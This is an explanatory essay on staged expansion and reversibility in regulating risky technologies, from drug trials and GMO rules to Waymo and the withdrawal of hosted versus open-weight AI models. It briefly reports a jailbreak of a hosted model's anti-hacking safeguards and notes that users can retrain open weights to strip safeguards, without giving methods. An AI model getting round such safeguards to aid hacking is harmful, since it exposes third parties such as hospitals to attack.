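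A self-driving car could avoid catastrophe by never leaving the garage, so a useful learner must also earn rewards. In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues consider environments where any action can have permanent effects and the learner is never reset. They measure regret by comparing the learner's rewards with those of a mentor who starts in the same state but follows its own path. If the mentor reaches "Heaven", where rewards are always high, and the learner gets stuck in "Hell", where they are always low, the learner's regret grows every round.

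They prove that any algorithm with a strong enough general guarantee against catastrophe also earns nearly as much as the mentor. A learner that ends up on a worse path can lose at most 1 per round, or T over T rounds. If the chance of this shrinks toward zero as T grows, the expected loss per round does too. They think this may be the first formal proof that a learner can earn high rewards and become self-sufficient in an unknown environment with unlimited states, irreversible errors and no resets.

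Earlier results assumed a simpler environment or required far more computing power. Kosoy had already proved a regret guarantee for a learner that delegates some decisions to an advisor. The advisor must never enter a trap and must have at least a small chance of taking the best action. The learner can then do better than the advisor by learning which of the advisor's safe actions work best. But the proof covers only a finite number of states and of hypotheses about the environment.

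Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow much more complex environments. Their learner takes the most probable models of the world until their combined probability reaches, say, 95 percent. It then chooses the policy that does best in the worst of those models, and sometimes defers to a mentor. If the designers make it pessimistic enough, it will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, even one they didn't think to list as a danger. However, nobody can compute such a policy in general.

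### Mentors, unfamiliar situations and dimensions

All these learners depend on the quality of the mentor, because low regret offers little protection if the mentor would also cause a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes uses of AI should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

The mentor in these models demonstrates what to do, which is easier than judging someone else's plan. Cohen and colleagues observe that a mentor may never take some very dangerous series of actions because it is complicated and unfamiliar, but may also fail to recognise the danger when the learner proposes it. The same problem can arise when an AI agent asks a user to confirm an action, because the user has to spot the mistake.

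The learner must also recognise unfamiliar situations. In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues describe two X-rays showing spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres. The risk of cancer is probably similar, so advice about one should apply to the other. But if the risk jumped between those sizes, a learner that compared only size would wrongly treat the second case as familiar and not ask for help. The proof requires the learner to measure similarity perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to reliably detecting inputs unlike those a system has seen, which is an unsolved problem in machine learning.

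Finally, the guarantees weaken as situations become more complex. The number of dimensions, n, is roughly the number of separate features needed to describe a situation. In the 2025 paper, the guaranteed limit on the share of rounds spent asking falls in proportion to T^(−1/(2n + 2)). Leaving out constant factors, this gives the following figures:

| Dimensions | Share of a million rounds spent asking | Rounds before the share falls to 10% |
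|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10 thousand |
| 2 | 10% | 1 million |
| 5 | 32% | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 53% | 10 billion trillion |

These are upper limits, so a real learner might ask less often. Plaut and colleagues also suggest giving it a set of examples before it starts, so that it doesn't have to ask about every kind of situation. But a driver or a doctor deals with far more than ten features, so the proof gives almost no assurance that a learner in those jobs would become self-sufficient within a realistic time.

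### What could mentor a society

When a technology is new, no one has decades of experience using it safely that a society could learn from. The experience of a country that adopted it earlier may be almost as useful, if that country's conditions are similar and the harms stay within its borders. For a risk to the whole world, such as human extinction, there is no other society to learn from.

Existing practice can also play this role, because Cohen and Hutter allow the mentor to be any policy already known to be safe, even if people would like to improve on it. A regulator could permit a new technology in uses similar to those with a good record and keep the old technology for everything else, much as the algorithm does. This fails if the old technology is itself unsafe, for example because it is slowly damaging the climate.

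In biology and medicine, Taleb and colleagues distrust expert judgments of how closely a new technology resembles older ones, citing drugs such as thalidomide. They trust nature's long record of survival more. But most new technologies have never existed in nature, so that record doesn't cover them. The record is also weaker evidence than its length suggests, because observers can exist only where life has survived, and they would find a record of survival even if the risks had been high.

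People also learn from accidents that could have been much worse. Plaut and colleagues mention someone who becomes more careful with food after a bad case of food poisoning. Their model leaves out this kind of learning, although it may be the best substitute when no mentor is available. Learning from such accidents works only if they happen before the fatal one and have similar causes.

A society can try to get such lessons by keeping its trials small and separate. Taleb and colleagues favour this approach because people can learn how to improve from a local failure but not from a global one. But they also stress that harm often grows faster than its cause. A fall from 10 metres does far more than ten times the damage of a fall from 1 metre, so someone who had only fallen 1 metre would badly underestimate the danger. Likewise, a trial small enough to be safe may be too small to show what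 the technology would do at full scale.

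## Expanding a risky activity step by step

Staged expansion is a middle course between allowing an activity everywhere at once and forbidding it. People run a series of trials, each larger than the one before. They keep the first trial small enough that they could bear its worst outcome, watch what happens, and then expand the activity, keep it at its current size, or stop it.

Suppose a new product injures 1 in 50 of its users, and nobody knows this. If a firm sells it to a million people at once, the product will injure about 20,000 of them. If the firm starts with 10 people, moves on to 100 and then 1,000, and stops after any stage in which someone gets hurt, the product will injure about four people on average. But expanding in stages works only if injuries appear before the next stage begins and someone recognises the cause.

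### Drug trials

In the United States, a company that wants to try a new drug on people first sends its laboratory results to the FDA, which has 30 days to block the trial. An ethics committee must also approve the trial. Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 100 people and tests safety and dosage. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients and looks for signs of benefit. Phase 3 typically compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients. The FDA then decides whether the company may sell the drug.

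Cancer researchers often use a "3 + 3" rule to raise the dose in phase 1 trials. They give a dose to three patients, and if none has a serious side effect, they give the next three a higher dose. If one patient has a serious side effect, they try the same dose on three more and go higher only if none of those three has one. If two or more patients at the same dose have serious side effects, the researchers stop raising the dose.

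If each patient has a probability p of a serious side effect at some dose, the chance that the researchers will go higher is

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³

The probability of going past a dose is 91 percent if it seriously harms 10 percent of patients, 49 percent if it harms 30 percent, and 17 percent if it harms 50 percent. So the rule usually stops at very toxic doses, but it often goes past one that harms 30 percent of patients, because three to six people don't provide much evidence.

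The pace of a trial matters too. In 2006, researchers at Northwick Park Hospital in London gave an experimental antibody, TGN1412, to six healthy men about ten minutes apart. All six suffered organ failure, although the dose was a five-hundredth of one that monkeys had tolerated. The reactions began within about 90 minutes, so waiting a day after treating the first man could have spared the other five. European regulators have since advised researchers to treat one person first and wait before treating others.

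In larger trials, an independent committee checks the results while the trial is still running and can recommend ending it. The committee uses a stopping rule, a form of conditional escalation whose trigger the researchers choose before they see any data. The rule has to account for repeated checks. If a committee checks a useless drug five times and accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm each time, the overall risk is about 14 percent. Stopping rules therefore require stronger evidence at the early checks.

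Such a committee can detect harm that doctors have missed, as in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. Doctors were already prescribing two drugs, encainide and flecainide, to people who had had heart attacks, because the drugs calmed irregular heartbeats. Investigators stopped testing the two drugs in 1989, after 63 of 755 patients on them had died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. Doctors had not noticed the extra deaths in years of ordinary use because heart patients often die anyway and there was no comparison group.

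Even a large trial can miss a rare harm. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, at the usual 95 percent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is about three divided by the number of patients. If ten million people then took the drug, 10,000 of them could suffer the side effect.

### Recombinant DNA after Asilomar

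Biologists set up a staged procedure for genetic engineering before it had harmed anyone. In 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked researchers to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genes from different organisms. One fear was that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people.

In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to replace most of the moratorium with containment precautions, which were stricter for experiments that seemed more dangerous. Containment could be physical, such as a sealed laboratory, or biological, such as weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. They also agreed to keep postponing the most dangerous experiments.

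The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research in the United States, turned this plan into guidelines in 1976. They set four levels of physical containment and banned some experiments, including any deliberate release into the environment. The NIH director could change the rules on the advice of an expert committee, and local committees supervised the laboratories. The guidelines bound only institutions that took NIH money, though many companies followed them voluntarily.

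Much of the evidence for relaxing the rules came from experiments done under containment. Researchers found that the standard laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* survived poorly in the human gut. In another experiment, mice that ate bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus did not become infected. The NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1979, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments from them.

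The procedure succeeded partly because scientists could study the danger without exposing the public to it. It also helped that many researchers wanted looser rules and could produce the evidence for them, whereas few people had much reason to campaign for cyclamate. But the people who wrote the first rules therefore had an interest in the work going ahead, and they left biological weapons and most ethical questions off the agenda.

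### The EU's step-by-step principle

EU law applies staged expansion to the release of genetically modified organisms (GMOs). The preamble to Directive 2001/18/EC calls this the "step by step" principle. Developers may gradually reduce containment and increase the scale of release, but only if an evaluation of the earlier steps shows that the next one can go ahead.

In the EU, a modified plant normally starts in a laboratory or greenhouse, under separate rules. To plant it in a field trial, the developer must send an environmental risk assessment to the national authority, which has 90 days to decide. To sell it, the developer needs satisfactory results from field tests and a plan for monitoring its effects after release. A national authority assesses the application, but the decision moves to the EU level if another member state objects.

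Permission to sell a GMO under the directive lasts at most ten years. To keep selling it after that, the developer must apply for renewal and report what the monitoring found. If new evidence of danger appears before the permission expires, a member state can provisionally ban the product on its own territory.

The process can also stall without any bad results. In 2006, a World Trade Organization panel found that the EU had unduly delayed new approvals through an undeclared moratorium between 1999 and 2003. A developer whose field trials had gone well could still wait years for approval.

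### Why a required test can work better than a tax

A government could instead charge developers for the harm they cause and let them decide how fast to expand. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this can fail when developers are more optimistic than the regulator. In their model, a developer can release an AI product to everyone or test it on a limited group first. A larger test is more likely to reveal the product's risks, but each extra tester raises that chance by less than the one before.

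Suppose a million people might use the product, and a test on 100,000 would certainly show whether it is worth having. With n testers, the chance of getting an answer is the square root of n/100,000. The regulator expects each tester to cost society a net €10. An answer is worth an average of €1 for each of the million people, because the regulator could then approve the product only if it is worth having.

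The best test then has 25,000 people. It has a 50 percent chance of giving an answer, so its expected benefit is €500,000, against an expected cost of €250,000. Guerreiro and colleagues give a general formula for the number of testers:

n = K × (aΛN / K)^(1/(1 − a))

N is the population and K is the number of testers that guarantees an answer. The exponent a is one half here, and lower values mean that small tests are more informative. Λ, which is 0.1 here, is the expected gain per person from a better decision later divided by the expected loss per tester now. If the formula gives more than K, the test should have K people.

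Now suppose the developer has to pay for any damage, but expects a loss of only €5 per tester. Λ is then 0.2, and the developer will test the product on 100,000 people. The regulator estimates that this test would cost €1 million and bring €1 million in benefits, so society would gain nothing from it.

A higher tax could correct for the developer's optimism if the regulator knew how optimistic the developer was. But optimists would have to pay more, so developers would have a reason to pretend to be pessimists. A single tax rate would make some tests too large and others too small.

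A limit of 25,000 testers avoids this problem. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that every developer is at least as optimistic as the regulator, so each wants at least 25,000 testers, and the limit holds them all to that number. After the test, the regulator either approves the product or orders its withdrawal. This two-stage rule achieves the best possible outcome without requiring the regulator to know what the developers believe.

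The result uses the regulator's beliefs as the standard for judging what is best. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability for damage works well if developers know much more about the risks than regulators do, the two broadly agree, and courts can enforce the payments.

The rule also depends on being able to withdraw the product. They find that if the first release cannot be reversed, the regulator should either allow the product or forbid it at the outset. But they model irreversibility by giving the second period no weight, which also removes the benefit of protecting people who have not yet adopted the product. In Gans's model, that benefit can make partial adoption worthwhile even when it is permanent. The allow-or-forbid conclusion therefore applies to a product that reaches everyone once it is released, but not to one whose harm is limited to its first users.

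### A speed limit when nobody can go back

Koh and Sanguanmoo study a technology that nobody can scale back, so the regulator can control only how fast it grows. The firm may know more about the danger than the regulator does. The firm also wants to expand at least as much as society would, perhaps because it bears less of the harm or keeps more of the gains.

Their solution is an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the regulator caps the technology's expansion at the level it would choose if it were in charge and had only its own information. The firm can stay below the cap without paying any tax, and the regulator revises the cap as evidence arrives.

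In Gans's model, for example, if adoption is permanent and the chance of harm is 20 percent, the planner should let 69 percent of the economy adopt AI in the first period. This speed limit would rise to 100 percent in the second period if no harm had appeared, and otherwise stay at 69 percent.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this policy gives society the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm knows and however keen it is to expand. If the firm knows nothing extra and always expands to the cap, society does as well as it would with the regulator in charge. No policy can guarantee more than this, because the firm may know nothing extra. If the firm stops short of the cap, it probably has bad news or expects some, and news that deters a firm this keen to expand should deter society too.

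The proof would fail for a firm that was more cautious than society. A vaccine maker might have to pay for every injury but earn little from the epidemics it prevented. It could stop too early, and a cap would not make it continue. The regulator would also still have to estimate the benefits and harms that determine the cap.

Such a cap needs regular review. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends periodic review as the default for emerging technologies, and separate planning for extreme outcomes.

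### Red, amber and green zones

A regulator can make two kinds of mistake, stopping a harmless product or allowing a harmful one. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, uses the expected costs of these mistakes to work out when a regulator should wait for more evidence. The calculation starts with a ratio:

r = (probability the product is harmless × cost of wrongly stopping it) / (probability it is harmful × cost of wrongly allowing it)

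In the red zone, where r is very low, the regulator should stop the product because almost no test result would justify the risk of allowing it. In the green zone, where r is very high, the regulator should allow it. In the amber zone between them, the evidence could change the decision, so the regulator should wait and monitor.

The size of the amber zone depends on how well tests can tell harmful products from harmless ones. Kaivanto measures this by d′, the gap between the average results for the two kinds of product, in standard deviations. If harmless products score 0 on average, the regulator should stop any product that scores above ln(r)/d′ + d′/2. Suppose a product is in the red or green zone when there is at most about a 1 percent chance that a test would change the decision. The boundaries are then roughly as follows:

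| Quality of the test (d′) | Red zone | Amber zone | Green zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | r below 0.62 | 0.62 to 1.6 | r above 1.6 |
| 0.5 | r below 0.28 | 0.28 to 3.6 | r above 3.6 |
| 1 | r below 0.06 | 0.06 to 17 | r above 17 |
| 2 | r below 0.001 | 0.001 to 770 | r above 770 |

Suppose a product has a 10 percent chance of being harmful. Wrongly stopping it would cost €100 million, and wrongly allowing it nationwide would cost €9 billion, so r is 0.1. If d′ is 0.5, the product is in the red zone. A trial in a tenth of the country might cut the cost of wrongly allowing it to €900 million, which would raise r to 1 and move the product into the amber zone. A better test that raised d′ to 1 would also move it into the amber zone, even if r stayed at 0.1.

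If people don't trust the science at all, d′ is effectively zero for them and the amber zone disappears. One group could then demand a ban and another complete freedom, even if their estimates of the costs differ only slightly. Kaivanto suggests this could help explain why debates about AI become polarised.

The method requires a list of the ways people might use a product and the harm each mistake would cause. Kaivanto thinks a regulator can make this list for a specific application of AI, such as a medical device, but not for a general-purpose model whose uses are open-ended.

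### Regulatory sandboxes

Kaivanto's model gives a reason to use regulatory sandboxes, in which selected firms try new products on a limited scale under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened an early sandbox for financial technology in 2016. Kaivanto cites a database that listed 142 active sandboxes worldwide in 2024. The EU's AI Act, as adopted that year, required each member state to have at least one AI sandbox by August 2026.

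In *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), the law professor Hilary Allen argues that little evidence supports this enthusiasm. The best studies show that firms in a sandbox find it easier to raise money. Investors may have learned more about these firms, or just treated admission as a sign of regulators' approval. Neither explanation shows that customers benefited or that regulators made better rules.

Allen also doubts how much regulators can learn from sandboxes. Because firms volunteer, regulators learn nothing about firms that already comply with the law or claim that it doesn't apply to them. Officials who have chosen and helped a firm may start to want it to succeed. Sandboxes are also expensive, and almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed for a 2019 report that Allen cites had significantly underestimated the resources they would need. The report concluded that regulators could answer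 most of their questions without a live test.

An attempt to run tests across several countries produced very little. Of 38 applications, nine passed the assessment, and two firms reached live testing.

Most of Allen's evidence comes from finance, and a lack of good studies doesn't show that sandboxes fail. The objection is strongest against sandboxes that relax the rules for volunteers. The required test in Guerreiro and colleagues' model instead restricts every sufficiently risky product until the results are in, but it still relies on regulators who can judge those results independently.

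### Waymo's expansion and its freeway pause

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, has expanded in stages. In California, a company needs separate permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test cars with a safety driver, to test them without one and to deploy them. Another state agency licenses the taxi rides. Waymo added cities gradually and carried the public on ordinary streets for years before offering freeway rides.

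Waymo was running driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas by November 2026, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter). *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) gives the number as 13, five of them with freeway service.

The overall safety record supports this expansion. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports Waymo's estimate that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That implies about 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,025.

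The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, also found a large difference. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. The exact percentages are therefore less certain than the direction of the difference.

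Waymo's record is weaker evidence about deaths, which are irreversible. In the United States, roughly 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below this average. Waymo has only recently driven that far, and its software kept changing along the way.

A good average can also hide a problem in one situation. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars in June 2026 because their software could fail to recognise freeway construction zones and closed ramps. Waymo had already stopped its freeway rides once that year, but the problem returned after it resumed them.

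On November 11 California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations on them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Three cars had entered a construction closure near Burlingame, and a separate incident had involved highway patrol cars, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). The order covered only California, but Waymo voluntarily stopped freeway rides in its other markets. The ban will remain until the company shows that it has taken effective corrective action.

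Waymo then filed two more recalls. One was for a fault at intersections where a person directs traffic, which Waymo had already fixed. The other was for a fault that let its cars enter closed freeway lanes, which had happened 11 times and had no final fix by late November, according to Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report of 3,871 recalled cars instead of 4,488. Waymo said the closed-lane fault had caused no reported collisions or injuries.

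In one respect, this is how staged expansion should work. The DMV acted on near misses before anyone got hurt, and restricted only the kind of road where the cars were failing. Waymo could take its cars off freeways quickly and keep operating on city streets. If a car had hit a road worker, withdrawing the service would have protected other workers but would not have undone the harm.

The return to freeways after the first halt is less reassuring because it relied on a repair that proved inadequate. "Effective corrective action" is also a looser standard than a drug trial's stopping rule, which sets numerical thresholds in advance. A regulator could require the cars to handle a fixed number of lane closures with safety drivers on board. Even 100 closures without a mistake would not rule out an error rate of up to 3 percent.

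### When small trials mislead

A staged procedure can miss harms that depend on the number of users. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across part of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and stationary cars blocked the streets. A trial with ten cars probably would not have revealed this, because the staff could have answered every request.

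A small trial is useful only if its lessons apply at full scale. In the *Pilot Early, Commit Late* model, running a pilot is better than waiting only if the skills a company gains are worth more to its later deployment than the pilot costs. A pilot in which the company's best engineers supervise every answer may teach it little about how the system runs without them.

Other harms take longer to appear than any reasonable trial lasts. From the 1940s, doctors prescribed the hormone diethylstilbestrol (DES) to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. In 1971 researchers linked it to a rare vaginal cancer in the women's daughters, who were mostly in their teens or early twenties. A trial that followed the mothers and babies for five years would have missed these cancers. Slower expansion helps with such harms only if each stage lasts long enough for the damage to show, which can mean decades.

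Staged expansion also depends on the activity staying within its limits. In 2002 a company planted about 400 acres in Oregon with creeping bentgrass, a lawn grass that it had modified to survive a common weedkiller. The field trial was meant to be a small step, but it released the modified gene into the surrounding area, where pollen fertilised plants up to 21 kilometres away. Researchers were still finding resistant grass in the area three years after the company had taken the fields out of production.

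Software can escape from a trial in the same way. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program meant to spread quietly across the early internet. He misjudged how often it would copy itself, and it disabled thousands of computers before he could act. When something can copy itself, the first trial outside containment may also be the full release, so the evidence for allowing that trial has to come from tests inside containment.

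## Withdrawing an AI model after release

Developers release AI models in two main ways. A hosted model stays on computers the developer controls, and people use it over the internet. With open weights, the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so that anyone can copy and run it. A hosted release can be a trial because the developer can end it. Publishing the weights is more like planting the modified bentgrass outdoors, because the developer no longer controls where copies go.

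### Switching off a hosted model

Anthropic, an American AI company, released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around the model's safeguards against misuse for hacking. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the model off for everyone.

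According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company fixed the problem by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks risky requests. The classifier stopped the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The government lifted its order on June 30, and the model was available again the next day.

The four questions about reversibility have fairly clear answers here. One company could withdraw the model almost at once, and most of the burden fell on users, who had to use other models for 19 days. The model returned with a new classifier that also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so users did not get back quite what they had lost.

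Hosting also made the restriction easy to undo. If the government was wrong to act, its mistake lasted less than three weeks, whereas the American ban on cyclamate has lasted more than fifty years. By Pindyck's reasoning, a restriction that is so easy to lift needs less evidence. Anthropic objected that a narrow flaw was no reason to recall a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. Even short restrictions become harmful if governments impose one every time somebody finds a flaw.

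All of this assumes that nobody has stolen the weights. A stolen copy would be as hard to recall as one the developer had published.

### Why nobody can recall open weights

The US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration studied open weights for President Biden. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), explains why developers lose control of a model when they publish its weights. They can't take back access to the model or see what users do with it. Users can retrain it to remove its safeguards, then share the altered version.

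A website can delete a model's files, but people who have already downloaded them can share them by other means. The French company Mistral published its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

The copies may be permanent, but people still need computers to run them. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives the size of its weights as 1.56 terabytes. That fits on an external hard drive, but running the model takes far more hardware than most people own. NTIA notes that large models are more likely to depend on commercial data centres, which affects how effective legal demands to remove them are. Governments and hosting companies might therefore be able to restrict much of a large model's use even though its developer could not. This protection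 will weaken as computers improve.

Some open models also spread much less than others. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, compared downloads in the first month after release. People downloaded Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking only 10 percent as often as DeepSeek R1, and less than 5 percent as often as gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI. If a model is dangerous, a low download count is only slightly reassuring, since an attacker may need only one copy.

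### What withdrawal leaves behind

Even a complete withdrawal doesn't restore the world as it was before the release:

| | Hosted model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the model | Developer keeps them, barring theft | Stay with everyone who downloaded them |
| Past outputs | Remain | Remain, and copies can produce more |
| Knowledge passed on | Remains with users and other models | Remains with users and other models |
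| Users who depend on the model | Lose access at once | Can keep running their copies |

If a hosted model gives an attacker working code for breaking into a hospital's computers, the attacker still has the code after the developer switches the model off the next day. The hospital may still be able to prevent the harm by repairing its software, but the developer can't do this alone, so the work falls to a hospital that had no say in the release.

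Developers can also transfer knowledge from one model to another through distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weaker results on hacking tasks. If so, distillation transfers some abilities better than others. Withdrawing the original model would stop further distillation from it but would leave the new model as capable as before.

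Users who depend on a model may prefer a release that nobody can reverse, even though people who worry about misuse want one that can be reversed. A clinic abroad that had built its records system on Fable 5, for example, would have lost the model in an evening because of an American order. With open weights, it could have kept using the model.

### Widening access by degrees

OpenAI released the weights of GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible news stories, in stages in 2019. It feared that people would use the model for disinformation and spam, so in February it published only a small version. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. By then two researchers from Brown University had built and published a model of similar size. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse, but it had controlled the pace of release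 only until others could build a similar model. GPT-2 was also so much weaker than current models that its record provides little evidence about their risks.

Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic kept the model's weights private and limited who could use the hosted version. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on April 7, announced access for 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and for more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. The company had no plans to release the model generally.

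Guerreiro and colleagues treat Glasswing as a real example of the limited testing in their theory. Anthropic planned to publish what it learned within 90 days, but its main aim was to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Koh and Sanguanmoo count this kind of preparation among the benefits of waiting.

By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The company expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. It also acknowledged that confirming flaws, reporting them and getting repairs installed now took longer than finding them. A year's head start helps a water company only if someone updates its software in that time.

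Anthropic wrote in the same announcement, dated June 2, that no developer it knew of had yet built safeguards good enough for a general release. A week later it released Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5 but much stronger safeguards. Testers had spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards without finding a method that defeated them broadly. But Anthropic did not specify in either the April or the June announcement what result would permit the next stage. Outsiders could see access widening in steps but, unlike with a drug trial's stopping rule, could not check whether the evidence from one step had justified the next.

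The division between vetted users and the public has lasted. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model for vetted security and biology researchers, while the public gets Fable 5.2, the same model with safeguards that block or limit risky work. In the summer of 2026, the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to the German broadcaster DW.

### From a hosted model to open weights

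Moonshot offered K3 only as a hosted model for about eleven days before releasing its weights. On launch day, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) promised the weights by July 27. In between, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested the model's hacking ability. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), published on July 23, found that K3 was well behind the best closed models but ahead of GLM-5.2, until then the most capable open model at hacking. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Moonshot released the weights on July 27, as promised.

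Delaying a model's release for testing has option value only if the results could change the decision to release it. Suppose a month's delay costs the public €20 million in lost benefits, and there is a 2 percent chance that releasing the model would do a net €2 billion of harm. If a month of testing were certain to reveal the danger, waiting would prevent €40 million of harm on average, which is more than the delay costs. If the tests had only a 25 percent chance of revealing it, waiting would prevent €10 million of harm on average, and the developer should release the model now. If the developer would release the model after the month whatever the tests showed, waiting would prevent no harm unless others used the time to prepare.

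Baptista (2026) reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that, as a precaution, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the text and practice tasks used to train its next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, while keeping the model's general programming skills. Moonshot launched the hosted version on October 23 and promised to release the weights by November 4.

To see what the cuts achieved, Moonshot also tested a version trained without them. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores on the company's test of exploiting real software flaws:

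| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts worked, but they removed only about a sixth of K3.1 Pro's improvement over K3, which was about 48 percentage points and would have been about 57 without them. The effect was probably small because exploiting software draws on the same skills as writing and repairing it, and Moonshot wanted to keep those skills.

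Moonshot was right to take its precaution before release, because nobody can undo the release. Anthropic could add a classifier to Fable 5 after somebody found a flaw, because every request passes through its computers. Moonshot can't do that for downloaded copies of K3.1 Pro, and users can remove any filter that comes with the weights. A precaution is more likely to last if it is part of the model itself, since teaching K3.1 Pro the missing material takes more effort than switching off a filter. But the released model's score of 81 percent measures only what it could do on the day of release, not how far a determined user could raise the score with further training.

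### How much risk a release adds

Moonshot said it aimed to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a version of what NTIA calls the marginal risk test, under which regulators should judge open weights by the danger they add beyond what existing technology, including closed models, already makes possible. Banning an open model achieves little if a library book gives the same dangerous instructions.

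K3.1 Pro does fairly well by this test. Anyone who could download DeepSeek's model already had a slightly better tool by Moonshot's measure, but K3.1 Pro without the cuts would have been better than DeepSeek's model. An average score can hide differences, though, because one model may solve tasks that the other can't.

The withdrawal of Fable 5 also raised the question of how much risk the model added. Anthropic tested other models on the reported task and found that all of them, including its small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's open Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. On that evidence, attackers could get from other models anything they lost when Fable 5 was recalled. The government could still have worried that the technique might lead to others that unlocked more of Fable 5's abilities. The risk added by a flaw in a safeguard depends on everything the flaw might expose,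 which is harder to test than one example.

The result also depends on what the release is compared with. A closed model may be better at hacking than an open one, but its developer can block requests and ban users. An attacker who can't get past those controls gains a lot from a weaker model that has no such controls. The fair comparison is therefore with the models an attacker can actually obtain, so it is less reassuring that K3.1 Pro trails the best closed models than that it trails DeepSeek's open one.

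Repeated releases can also add up to a large increase, because each one raises the baseline for judging the next. If a regulator ignored any increase of 5 percentage points or less, ten releases could take open models from K3's 33 percent to K3.1 Pro's 81 percent without any of them exceeding that limit. This is Stefánsson's objection to ignoring small risks, and the problem is worse here because nobody can withdraw the earlier releases to lower the baseline.

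### The case for open weights

A developer can delay publishing a model's weights but can't take them back afterwards. That looks like Arrow and Fisher's case for waiting, but the benefits lost in the meantime may be irreversible too. An open model might let a town's water company find a flaw in its old control software, but a later release won't help if criminals find the flaw first. Moonshot makes this argument, pointing out that open models let more organisations inspect their own software, including older systems that get little attention. Removing hacking skills from a model therefore also deprives defenders of some of those skills.

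Open weights also allow people to use AI without sending their data to a developer, which matters to hospitals and banks. They help smaller firms and universities take part in AI research, which reduces the power of a few large companies. They can increase the capacity available to run a model, too. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Once the weights were public, other companies could host the model.

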